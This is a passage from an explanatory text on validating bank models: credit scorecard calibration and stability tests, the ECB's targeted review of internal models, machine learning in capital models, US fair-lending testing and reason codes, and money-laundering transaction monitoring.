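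The standard error of 0.1 percentage points assumes that borrowers default independently, but they default together when unemployment rises. If any two borrowers' defaults have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$. With $\rho$ at 0.001, it rises to 0.45 percentage points, and the gap shrinks from ten standard errors to about two. The gap could therefore come from a bad year rather than a bad model. This distinction matters for setting capital, because EU rules require the estimate to reflect the average default rate over many years. For deciding whom to lend to next month, the bank should probably raise the estimates either way.

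Validators do not have to wait for defaults to notice that something has changed. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of borrowers in each band with the share at development:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{k}(a_k-e_k)\ln\frac{a_k}{e_k}$$

Here $e_k$ is the share of band $k$ at development and $a_k$ is its share now. The five terms, in table order, are 0.041, 0.011, 0, 0.014 and 0.069, so the PSI is about 0.135. Many banks follow a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, 0.1 to 0.25 needs an investigation, and anything higher suggests that the model may no longer fit. These limits are conventions with little theory behind them. With 20,000 loans in both samples, chance alone would give a PSI of about 0.0004, so 0.135 is a real shift. With only 100 recent loans, it would give about 0.04.

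The PSI doesn't show whether borrowers became safer or riskier. It would also be 0.135 if the shares had run from 10% in the safest band up to 30% in the riskiest. In this case borrowers seem to have become safer, since the old mix of bands would have implied a default rate of 2.68% and the new mix implies 2%. But the actual rate went up. Card companies may have raised their customers' limits, which would lower card use as a fraction of the limit and move people into safer bands even though they owed as much as before. The old mix would have implied 536 defaults, so higher limits would explain most of the gap between the 400 predicted defaults and the 600 actual ones. A weaker economy could explain the rest.

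### What each result should trigger

A test is of little use if nobody has decided in advance what to do about a bad result. For this scorecard, a reasonable plan would look like this:

| Result | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| PSI above 0.1 | Find out which input moved, check its data feed, and watch early missed payments more closely |
| Calibration fails but the ranking holds | Raise the estimates, review the cut-off and prices, and warn the staff who use the estimates for loss reserves or capital |
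| The AUC drops well below its level at development | Restrict the model and rebuild it |
| The out-of-time AUC is far below the out-of-sample AUC | Delay the launch until the developers know which variables stopped working |
| A simpler model does about as well | Use the simpler model, or write down why the complicated one is worth it |

Recalibration is easy. Raising the constant in the scorecard's formula from −4.0 to about −3.58 turns an estimate of 2% into 3% and leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged. It still changes decisions. The estimate for an applicant with no missed payments and 60% card use rises from 4.3% to 6.4%, and the bank now refuses her. A loss of ranking power is much harder to fix because adjusting the level of the estimates can't restore it, so the developers have to find new variables or new data.

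An examiner would check that the bank wrote down its limits before seeing the results. If the lending department can choose the limit afterwards, it will be tempted to accept 0.135.

### The ECB's targeted review

The ECB's review of capital models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, is the largest public test of how well banks do all this.

A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, which are the total of its loans and other assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its risk. If €100 million of car loans have a weight of 58%, they count as €58 million, and at the basic 8% minimum the bank needs about €4.6 million of capital for them. Most banks take the weights from fixed tables. A bank with an approved internal model instead calculates them with a formula that uses its own estimates, mainly of the probability of default and the loss given default, which is the share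 of a loan the bank loses when the borrower fails to pay.

Errors in these estimates directly change a bank's required capital. Under the international (Basel) formula for this type of consumer loan, a 2% probability of default and a 45% loss given default give a risk weight of about 58%. At a 3% probability of default the weight is about 63%, so in the example above the correct risk-weighted assets would be about 8% higher than the bank's figure. The weight is proportional to loss given default, so a bank that estimated 30% when the truth was 45% would understate its risk-weighted assets by a third.

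After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors worried that banks' models gave different results for similar risks and were too opaque to check. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), examiners carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held more than 85% of the assets of the banks under direct ECB supervision. Of these investigations, 85 covered models for consumers and small businesses, 76 covered models for larger companies and other portfolios with few defaults, 31 covered market risk, and 8 covered the risk that a trading partner defaults. Every team used the same data requests and inspection techniques, and experts from other countries' supervisors helped check the reports so that similar faults were treated alike.

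The examiners made more than 5,800 findings. The ECB grades findings from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high), and about 30% were F3 or F4. Investigations of consumer and small-business models produced 24 findings on average, with a maximum of just over 50. The table lists the faults in those models that are most relevant to the tests described above.

| Subject | Investigations with a finding | With an F3 or F4 finding |
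|---|---|---|
| Ranking borrowers by probability of default | 86% | 36% |
| Average default rate over many years | 71% | 29% |
| The bank's own regular review of its default estimates | 75% | 36% |
| Calculating losses on past defaults | 100% | 53% |
| The bank's own regular review of its loss estimates | 81% | 47% |
| Data management and data quality processes | 92% | 41% |

The two rows about the bank's own review concern validation most directly. Nearly half of the loss models had gaps in the analysis, for example because the bank did not run the minimum set of tests or had no suitable measure of performance. For portfolios with few defaults, some banks' procedures did not require back-testing of the models. Others did not specify how poor a test result had to be to trigger corrective action.

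The ECB also reviewed model governance at 55 banks. Internal validation accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings from that review, more than any other subject. Banks often lacked adequate tests or numerical limits for back-testing, ranking power, stability and overrides, and some had validators who were not properly independent. All eight investigations of trading-partner models had findings on validation and governance, and in 60% of the investigations these findings were severe.

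Other faults were in the models themselves, but good validators should have caught them. Examiners criticised more than half of the consumer and small-business models for poorly separating good borrowers from bad ones. Among banks that had few defaults of their own and used outside data, 57% had not properly checked whether those data resembled their own customers. Several models had not been recalibrated since the 2008–09 crisis. In the same group of portfolios, 35% of banks had no system for monitoring overrides, and 32% did not compare the model's performance before and after staff changed its ratings, so they could not know whether their staff's judgement helped.

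These percentages probably overstate the faults in an average model. The ECB chose credit models partly for their size and partly because of existing doubts about their performance, although it tried to keep the sample representative. Some findings also reflected older national interpretations of the rules, and about 7% of the findings on consumer and small-business models were not based on a binding requirement. But supervisors had already approved these models, and banks had a strong reason to maintain them because their capital requirements depended on them.

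### What the €275 billion measures

The investigations led to 253 binding decisions, including 55 that had not yet reached the banks when the ECB reported. About three quarters contained at least one limitation, which restricts or adjusts a model until the bank has fixed it. The ECB estimated that the limitations and the model changes it approved during the investigations would add about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, or 12% of the total that the investigated models covered. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, that is €22 billion of capital.

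Banks' ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points on average and by 0.51 at the median bank. For example, a bank with €13 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 13%, which would fall by 0.71 points if those assets rose to about €106 billion. The median increase in risk-weighted assets per investigation was 10% and the average was 26%, so a minority of models needed very large corrections. Market risk models accounted for only €11 billion of the increase, according to *ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models* in the trade publication Risk.net.

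The MFSA's *ECB’s large-scale review boosts reliability and comparability of banks’ internal models* (2021), a republication of the ECB's announcement of the results, attributes the lower ratios to banks holding more risk than they had estimated. The full account supports a weaker claim, because in several cases the ECB had no reliable measure of how wrong a model was. Where severe findings cast general doubt on the loss estimates, it imposed a floor at the standard values in the rules, such as 45% for ordinary unsecured loans to companies. Part of the €275 billion therefore reflects uncertainty about the models. The floors seem a sensible response to models nobody can verify, but they aren't evidence that the true losses would have been higher.

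The €275 billion figure also excludes the effect of repairs that banks still had to make, and some banks had improved or withdrawn models before the examiners arrived. It is best read as the review's immediate effect on capital requirements, and it could be above or below the total error in the models. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models if they corrected them.

### How much of this carries over to machine learning

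Most of the models in the review were conventional, either statistical scorecards or, for larger companies, formulas that relied heavily on expert judgement. Over 90% of the consumer and small-business default models used past missed payments as an input. But several of the most common faults did not depend on the type of model. A broken feed of card-use data causes the same errors in a tree model as in a scorecard, and a bank that sets no limits for its back-tests will not act on a failing model, whether it is a scorecard or a neural network.

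Machine learning also doesn't make it easier to estimate a long-run default rate. In the review, only 29% of the consumer and small-business default models used ten or more years of history. A bank with a million loans from five years has plenty of data about borrowers, but only five observations of how the economy affects them. More loans from those years help the model rank borrowers but don't add recessions to the data. Developers could make this problem worse if they favour recent years because the records are more detailed.

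Weak ranking is the main fault that machine learning may reduce, because flexible models are good at finding combinations of variables that a scorecard misses. A bank could therefore switch to machine learning, improve its model's AUC, and still have most of the problems the examiners found.

The ECB (2025) has since set out what it expects of these models in a new machine learning chapter of its guide to internal models (version 4.0, published in July 2025). The current edition from the ECB (2026) defines machine learning loosely, as complex techniques that have many parameters, model highly non-linear relationships or need a lot of data, and that have limited explainability. It explicitly leaves out logistic regression, so the definition includes the tree model but not the car loan scorecard. The guide is not binding, as the ECB (2026) stressed when it revised its guidance in June, and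 it doesn't record how many banks meet its expectations. It covers only models for calculating capital, so it doesn't apply to a machine learning model that a bank uses solely to approve loans. Validation teams also tend to spend most of their time on the capital models.

Banks appear to make limited use of machine learning in capital models. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common technical standards for banks, consulted on the subject and published *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023). Internal ratings-based (IRB) rules allow banks to use their own credit estimates to calculate capital. The report describes the use of machine learning as selective and covers the core modelling steps, the valuation of collateral, and challenger models in validation. Using machine learning as a challenger lets a bank learn from a flexible model without relying on it for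 capital. The difficulties the EBA lists are overfitting, staff skills, explainability, and deciding when a change to a model is big enough to need approval.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. A tree model with enough branches can in effect memorise that a particular borrower with three cards and a 2014 van defaulted. The basic check is to compare the model's performance on its training data with its performance on other data. If the AUC is 0.91 on the training loans, 0.76 out of sample and 0.72 out of time, most of the model's apparent advantage over a scorecard does not carry over to new loans.

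Overfitting can also spoil a model's calibration without changing the overall default rate. Developers of capital models often use the same loans twice, first to train the ranking and then to calculate the default rate in each band. Suppose 10,000 training loans include 268 defaults, and a ranking without overfitting would put 12 of them in the safest band of 2,000 loans and 128 in the riskiest. An overfitted model has partly memorised who defaulted, so it puts only 4 in the safest band and 164 in the riskiest. The bank then records a default rate of 0.2% for its safest borrowers when the true figure is 0.6%. The total is still 268, so a test on the whole portfolio misses the error. The ECB warns of this bias and expects banks to assess it. The obvious fix is to calculate the rate in each band from loans that the developers did not use for training.

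Many methods also process the loans in random order during training, so an applicant's estimated risk of default can be 5% in one run and 7% in another on the same data, on either side of the cut-off. The guide says validators should check how much the results change with this randomness and with the developers' settings, such as the number of branches in a tree. It also says banks should record enough detail to reproduce the model, including the random number seeds and, in some cases, the order of the loans.

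### Opacity

Validators can read the scorecard's two weights, but for a model with 500 trees they need a tool that estimates how much each variable contributes. The ECB wants such tools to explain both the model as a whole and the key variables behind each individual estimate. Explaining the whole model helps validators apply the old test of conceptual soundness. For example, if estimated risk rises with missed payments up to three and then falls, something is probably wrong with the data on people with four or more.

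These tools are approximations, and some are models themselves, so they can be wrong. The guide expects banks to document the tools' weaknesses and have validators review the tools at least once a year. It also expects banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and to weigh any gain in performance against the added complexity. The comparison with a simpler model matters more here than it did for the scorecard, because a bank has little justification for using an opaque model if it can't show a clear gain on out-of-time data.

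Because machine learning models can be opaque, a bank that uses them heavily may also need to separate its validators from its developers more strictly than it otherwise would. The ECB accepts different degrees of separation, from units that report to different senior managers to separate staff within one unit, though it considers the latter suitable only for small banks.

### Frequent retraining

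A bank might rebuild a scorecard every few years, but banks retrain some machine learning models every month, and other models adjust themselves as new data arrive. Frequent updates make the PRA's warning about small recalibrations more pressing, because monthly updates that each raised the average estimate by 2% would leave it 27% higher after a year. The ECB expects banks to justify using self-updating models, to stop material changes from taking effect automatically, and to detect when a series of small changes adds up to a material one. It also suggests that validators may have to review such models more often than once a year, the interval it sets for all capital models.

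Retraining weakens outcomes analysis as well. By the time a bank can test a two-year default estimate, monthly retraining has replaced the model 24 times. Validators can test the retraining procedure instead. For example, they can take the bank's records up to January 2019, run the procedure as it would have run then, score the loans made in the following month, and compare the estimates with defaults by early 2021. They repeat this for each later month. If the procedure gave well-calibrated models in most months but poor ones when interest rates rose quickly, the bank knows to distrust its current model when rates rise quickly again. The records must contain only what the bank knew at each date, without later corrections, and an examiner should probably ask about that before looking at the results.

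## Testing a credit model for discrimination and for the reasons it gives

A credit model can pass every accuracy test and still put the lender in breach of consumer law. The main US statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, and the CFPB writes most of its detailed rules, known as Regulation B. ECOA gives lenders two duties that examiners have tested in credit models. A lender must not discriminate on grounds such as race, national origin, religion, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. It must also give specific reasons to anyone it refuses. The OCC's review of seven large banks had already suggested that banks had little discrimination testing to show examiners.

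### Treatment, impact and proxies

Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a protected characteristic, such as giving women lower credit limits because they are women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy leaves one group much worse off without a good enough justification. For example, a lender might refuse all car loans below $10,000. The rule is the same for everyone, but if Black applicants ask for smaller loans on average, it shuts out a larger share of them.

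The law firm Steptoe's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, describes the test that Regulation B applied to such policies until July 2026. The policy had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact. Disputes were therefore often about whether there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another policy or model that serves the same need with a smaller gap between groups.

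A proxy variable stands in for a protected characteristic. A model with no field for race can recover much of the same information from a postcode, a school, or a combination of inputs that each look harmless. Choosing a variable because it tracks race is disparate treatment, but when a training algorithm selects that variable because it helps predict default, nobody intended to discriminate, and disparate impact is the more natural legal theory.

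American lenders generally may not ask applicants for cards or car loans about their race, so lenders and examiners estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If a fifth of the people labelled Black are in fact white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the measured approval rates will be about 59% and 48%, assuming mislabelled applicants are approved at the same rate as the rest of their true group. The examiner would then calculate the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white one as 0.81, when it is really 0.75.

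### What CFPB examiners found at card and car lenders

The most detailed public account of such an examination is the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on advanced technologies. The agency released it on January 17, 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2025), three days before the change of administration.

Examiners analysed approvals and pricing at credit card lenders and found disproportionately bad outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white ones. Credit scoring models contributed to the gaps in several card products, and the analysis suggested that part of this came from how the lenders had built or implemented the models. The lenders had not searched adequately for less discriminatory alternatives when they trained, developed or monitored their models.

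The examiners then built alternative models themselves, which is unusual. CFPB teams, which could include data scientists and software engineers, kept each lender's credit strategy, machine learning algorithm and external configuration variables, and applied open-source automated debiasing tools. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well.

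The CFPB did not specify the tools, but one common method changes the quantity that training minimises:

$$\min_f \; L(f) + \lambda\, D(f)$$

Here $L(f)$ is model $f$'s prediction error on past loans, $D(f)$ is the gap it produces between groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts. With $\lambda$ at zero, the developers get the original model. As they raise $\lambda$ in steps, they get a series of models with smaller gaps and usually somewhat lower accuracy. Training requires an estimate of each past borrower's race, but the finished model doesn't use race to score anyone.

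The examiners told the lenders to test their own models for disparities, document the business need that each model serves, and set a benchmark for judging whether it meets that need. Where a model produced a disparity, the lender had to search for alternatives with methods suited to the model's complexity, record how each alternative affected accuracy, explain its choice, and adopt an alternative "when appropriate". The examiners did not order the lenders to adopt the models that the exam teams had built. The lenders had begun to set up these searches by the time the CFPB published its findings.

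The car lenders' problem was the number of inputs. Some of their models used more than a thousand variables, many of them outside traditional credit scoring. A thousand variables make nearly half a million pairs, any of which might act as a proxy. The lenders had no process to ensure adequate review of the variables before choosing them. They kept any input that their analysis found contributed to accuracy, without assessing how much. They also lacked clear business reasons for using the inputs they had identified as most predictive of protected characteristics. Examiners told them to review inputs before use and to look for alternatives.

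The special edition is good evidence that these lenders had not looked for better models, but much weaker evidence of how much better the alternatives were, because the CFPB did not publish the number of lenders, the size of any gap or any accuracy figures. The CFPB also refers to institutions in the plural even where a finding may concern only one.

### Should the bank have to use the second model?

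Suppose 10,000 people apply for a card, 8,000 of them white and 2,000 Black. The bank's current model, A, approves 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. (US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Many lenders borrow the figure, although credit law never set one.) The developers then produce model B, which has a ratio of 0.85 but a slightly lower AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. If the bank issues 5,700 cards either way, the results are:

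| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60.0%) | 4,701 (58.8%) |
| Black applicants approved | 900 (45.0%) | 999 (50.0%) |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Suppose also that model B lets through 15 more people who default, at $4,000 each. The bank loses $60,000, or about $10.50 per card.

The case for requiring model B starts with the bank's stated need to predict default, which model B meets nearly as well. If validators measured both models on 10,000 past accounts with 600 defaults, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.011, so part of the difference could be chance. They can measure the difference more precisely than either AUC, because both models score the same people. A bank that would accept an AUC of 0.79 for a simpler model can't easily argue that 0.80 is essential. Refused applicants can't find model B themselves,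 since only the bank has the data.

On the other hand, at $10.50 per card, a lender with a million applicants would lose $6 million, and some of the people it newly approved would default and damage their credit records. The old test did not specify how much accuracy a bank should give up for more equality. For example, it did not establish whether model C would still be a reasonable alternative if it had a ratio of 0.90 and an AUC of 0.77. The measured improvement may also shrink on next year's applicants.

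The hardest objection to model B is that its developers used estimates of race in training and 99 fewer white applicants got cards, which critics regard as an indirect form of disparate treatment. Defenders can reply that model B scores everyone by the same formula, and that model A is hardly a neutral starting point because it resulted from the developers' fairly arbitrary choices of settings and variables. The bank could also avoid lowering any group's approval rate by approving more people. Keeping the white approval rate at 60% and raising the Black rate to 51% would mean issuing 120 more cards and taking on more risk.

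A duty to search for model B seems much easier to defend than a duty to adopt it. A search takes some computing and staff time, and it leaves a record that the bank, an examiner or a court can argue over. Most of the CFPB's directions were to search.

### The Apple Card inquiry

The ratio of 0.75 compares everyone who applied, and some of the gap may come from differences in income or debt that a lender can lawfully consider. A regression compares people who have similar credit records:

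$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha + \beta g + \gamma_1 x_1 + \dots + \gamma_k x_k$$

Here $q$ is the probability of approval, $g$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $x_1$ to $x_k$ are characteristics such as income and missed payments. If $\beta$ is close to zero, women had about the same chance of approval as men with the same characteristics.

New York's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, used regression to investigate the Apple Card and published the results in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

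The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact. Goldman Sachs could also explain each decision that the department received a complaint about, citing factors such as debts, missed payments and credit scores. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because the mortgage was in only one name.

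This is fairly strong evidence that Goldman Sachs did not treat women worse than men with the same credit records. It doesn't show whether the records themselves are fair. If wives appear on fewer mortgages, a regression that controls for credit history leaves that difference out of the gap it measures. The department acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality. Its report does not describe a search for an alternative model with a smaller gap, the test CFPB examiners later applied.

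The department did criticise the card's customer service and transparency. Federal law required an explanation only for refusals, so a woman who got a card with a very low limit had no right to know why. Goldman Sachs had also made cardholders wait six months to appeal, but it dropped that rule soon after the complaints appeared.

### Reasons for a refusal

When a lender refuses someone credit, Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders usually pick these reasons from a list of standard phrases, called reason codes, such as "balances too high compared with credit limits".

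Finding the main reason for a refusal can be difficult even with the car loan scorecard, whose formula is $z = -4.0 + 0.8m + 1.5u$. The bank refused an applicant with one missed payment ($m = 1$) and 60% of her card limit in use ($u = 0.6$). If the bank compares her with someone who has no missed payments and an unused card, the missed payment added 0.8 to her score and card use added 0.9, so card use is the main reason. If it compares her with a typical approved borrower, who has no missed payments and uses 30% of the limit, card use added only 0.45, so the missed payment is the main reason. Both calculations are correct, so the bank has to choose one reference borrower and use it for every applicant.

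For a machine learning model, the bank needs an attribution method, which divides the applicant's estimate among the variables. Many lenders use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out a group's winnings among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of variables, and $v(S)$ is the model's estimate when the variables in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference borrower's. To compute $\phi_i$, the software starts with the reference borrower's values, switches them to the applicant's one at a time, and records how much the estimate changes when it switches variable $i$. It averages that change over every possible order of switching. A simpler method starts with the applicant's values, switches one variable to the reference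 value, and records how far the estimate falls.

These methods can disagree. Suppose a tree model gives the reference borrower a 1% chance of default. It adds 9 percentage points if the applicant has high card use, sharply rising balances, or both, because the two signals largely carry the same information. It adds 4 points for a missed payment. An applicant with all three gets 14%, and the bank refuses her because it lends only below 6%.

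| Variable | Shapley value (percentage points) | Fall if only this variable changes |
|---|---|---|
| High card use | 4.5 | 0 |
| Sharply rising balances | 4.5 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 4.0 | 4 |

With Shapley values, the letter would list high card use and rising balances first. With the one-change method, it would list only the missed payment, because removing either card problem leaves the other in place. But without the missed payment, her estimate would be 10%, and the bank would still refuse her. If she paid down her cards enough to fix both card problems, it would be 5%, and she would get the loan.

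When a model uses a thousand variables, the way they are grouped also affects which reason ranks first. If ten measures of card debt contribute 0.5 points each and a missed payment contributes 4, the missed payment is the largest single factor, but card debt contributes 5 in total. Some explanation methods also test artificial combinations, such as an applicant who has no cards but is using 60% of her card limit. The training data contains no such people, so the model's estimates for them are unreliable.

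The CFPB accepted in 2025 that lenders might use methods that explain a decision after the fact, as long as they could validate the methods' accuracy. Examiners found that the car lenders they examined had not done enough to ensure they chose the reasons in their refusal letters properly when the refusal depended on a model score, and had not checked that the process gave accurate results. Examiners told the lenders to test the process. The lenders sent in validation reports, which the exam team was still reviewing at publication.

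A validator could run the method on a model whose correct answers are known, such as the scorecard. She could also run two methods on the same thousand refusals and count how often the main reason differs. Or she could change the factors listed in each letter and see whether the estimate falls by as much as the method implies. An examiner who asks for only one document should probably ask for the count of disagreements, because a bank that has never compared two methods won't have one.

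### Earnest

Much simpler problems can also cause letters to give wrong reasons, according to the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations against Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million in a July 2025 settlement, whose terms are in the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

When Earnest's staff manually refused an applicant, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, so staff picked another reason. A later system generated reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the model.

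The discrimination allegations centred on the cohort default rate, the average default rate on student loans at each college. Earnest used it in its refinancing model until September 2017. Two graduates with the same salary and perfect payment records could get different scores because their colleges had different default rates. The attorney general alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. The attorney general treated this as a risk of discrimination by national origin.

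The refinancing model in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's case against Earnest was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, although the office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, presented the case as one about AI. The alleged disparity did not require machine learning, and a basic comparison of scores by group might well have revealed it. The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required employees to send its compliance officer written certification of every new lending criterion, but no employee ever did. Earnest also designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate earlier decisions, which could carry forward any bias in them.

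The settlement bans Earnest from using the cohort default rate and school rank as inputs. It requires fair lending tests every year and after events such as a model update. Earnest must also keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters and test results, and report to the attorney general annually for three years. It must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and must be able to validate each reason on every notice. These requirements for reasons are more demanding than the standard the CFPB set for the car lenders.

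### How far federal agencies have withdrawn

By the time of the Earnest settlement, federal policy was moving the other way. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, describes it as a government-wide effort covering guidance, regulation and enforcement. The OCC removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair lending examinations, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the CFPB told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking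 for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) then changed the rule itself, deleting the passages on disparate impact and adding a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. The change was published on April 22 and has been in force since July 21.

The federal withdrawal is large but incomplete. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and many lenders face them under state law. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, expects the largest effects in credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some small business lending. The CFPB's 2025 special edition covered only the first two of these. A federal examiner who returned to those lenders today could still look for deliberate use of a proxy, and could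 check the reasons in refusal letters because the 2026 rule doesn't change the duty to give them. But she would have no clear basis in Regulation B for telling the lenders to search for less discriminatory models.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that law refers to the effects of an action, in the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". ECOA has no such phrase. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and the other characteristics, and the CFPB reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. The agency also argues that the Federal Reserve, which added the disparate impact language in 1977, relied only on congressional committee reports and never analysed the statute's text.

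Opponents answer that Congress passed ECOA shortly after the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs* (1971), an employment case in which the court also used the phrase "on the basis of". A 1976 Senate report said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. One federal appeals court has held that ECOA covers disparate impact, and others have assumed it does without deciding the question.

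On policy, the CFPB worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when designing their policies, and discourages cheaper or newer ways of lending. Opponents replied that the agency had offered no examples of lenders doing this. The debiasing method that minimises $L(f) + \lambda D(f)$ is arguably an example, since it uses estimates of race in training. But the opponents have the stronger argument about machine learning. Intent is hard to prove even when a person makes the decision. When training sets a model's weights for a thousand inputs, an examiner looking for direct evidence of intent will probably find none, however large the gap between groups.

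Neither side has good figures on what the change will do. GAO (2026) noted that the CFPB expects lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders but lacks the data to quantify them. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the rule an "open invitation" to discriminate. Some lenders who supported the rule told the CFPB they would have to keep testing anyway because of the Fair Housing Act and state law.

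The courts may still reverse the CFPB's rule. Fair housing groups sued in Washington on May 27, 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (Casey, 2026). Their co-plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software for finding less discriminatory models and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case, in Boston. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their complaint, which also challenges the rule's narrower protections for people discouraged from applying and its new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Washington plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and both sides will file arguments until January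 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). It expects the question to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

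## Testing models that look for money laundering

Lenders eventually learn which of their borrowers defaulted, but a bank that screens payments for money laundering rarely learns which of the payments it let through were criminal, because launderers hide what they do and the police trace only some of it. Outcomes analysis therefore works only for the payments the system flagged, which are a tiny share of the total.

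Suppose 400 of the million payments a bank handles in a month are laundering. (Nobody at the bank knows this number.) The monitoring system raises 2,000 alerts, each about one payment, and investigators find 100 of them suspicious. Two measures describe the result:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{100}{2{,}000} = 5\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{100}{400} = 25\%$$

Suppose a bank's monitoring system produces 2,000 alerts in a month, of which 100 prove suspicious, and misses another 300 laundering payments. Its precision, the share of alerts that prove suspicious, is 5%, and its recall, the share of laundering that it flags, is 25%. The bank can calculate precision every month but not recall, because it doesn't know about the 300 payments it missed. If it raises its alert thresholds and gets 800 alerts, 64 of them suspicious, precision improves to 8% and the investigators have 60% less work, but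 recall falls to 16%. The only visible sign of the damage is the drop in suspicious cases from 100 to 64, which a manager could easily attribute to a month with less laundering.

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to report transactions of $5,000 or more that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect are illicit. A bank's investigators therefore decide whether a payment looks suspicious, without establishing that a crime took place, and the bank seldom learns what the police concluded from its report. A validator who tests a model against the investigators' decisions is partly measuring how well the model agrees with the bank's own staff.

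### From a payment to a report

Transaction monitoring starts with a data feed, which copies payments and customer details from the bank's main records into the monitoring software. The software then applies either scenarios or a machine learning model. A scenario is a rule with adjustable thresholds, such as the one that flagged the restaurant owner's cash deposits. A machine learning model scores each customer or payment, and it can use more than payment records. GAO lists emails, text and audio among the material financial institutions analyse with AI to find illicit activity.

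Anything over the threshold becomes an alert. Staff or other software then triage the alerts, closing the obvious false alarms. An investigator looks into the rest and decides whether to file a Suspicious Activity Report, generally within 30 days of first detecting the facts behind it.

| Stage | What can go wrong | How a validator can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Some payments never arrive, or arrive with the wrong country | Count the records sent, loaded and rejected, and trace a few payments by hand |
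| Scenarios or scores | No scenario covers a new product, or the threshold is too high for it | Compare the list of products with the list of scenarios, and run invented laundering cases through the system |
| Alerts | A limit on numbers suppresses some alerts | Investigate a sample from just below the threshold |
| Triage | Staff or software close alerts that deserve investigation | Have investigators look again at a random sample of closed alerts, without seeing the first decision |
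| Investigation and report | Cases wait in a backlog, or the report leaves out a suspect | Time the cases, and give some to a second investigator |

The data feed is the easiest part to test because the bank knows what the result should be. Every payment in its main records that needs monitoring should appear in the monitoring system. Invented cases are also useful, but they only cover schemes the validator has thought of.

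### Sampling just below the threshold

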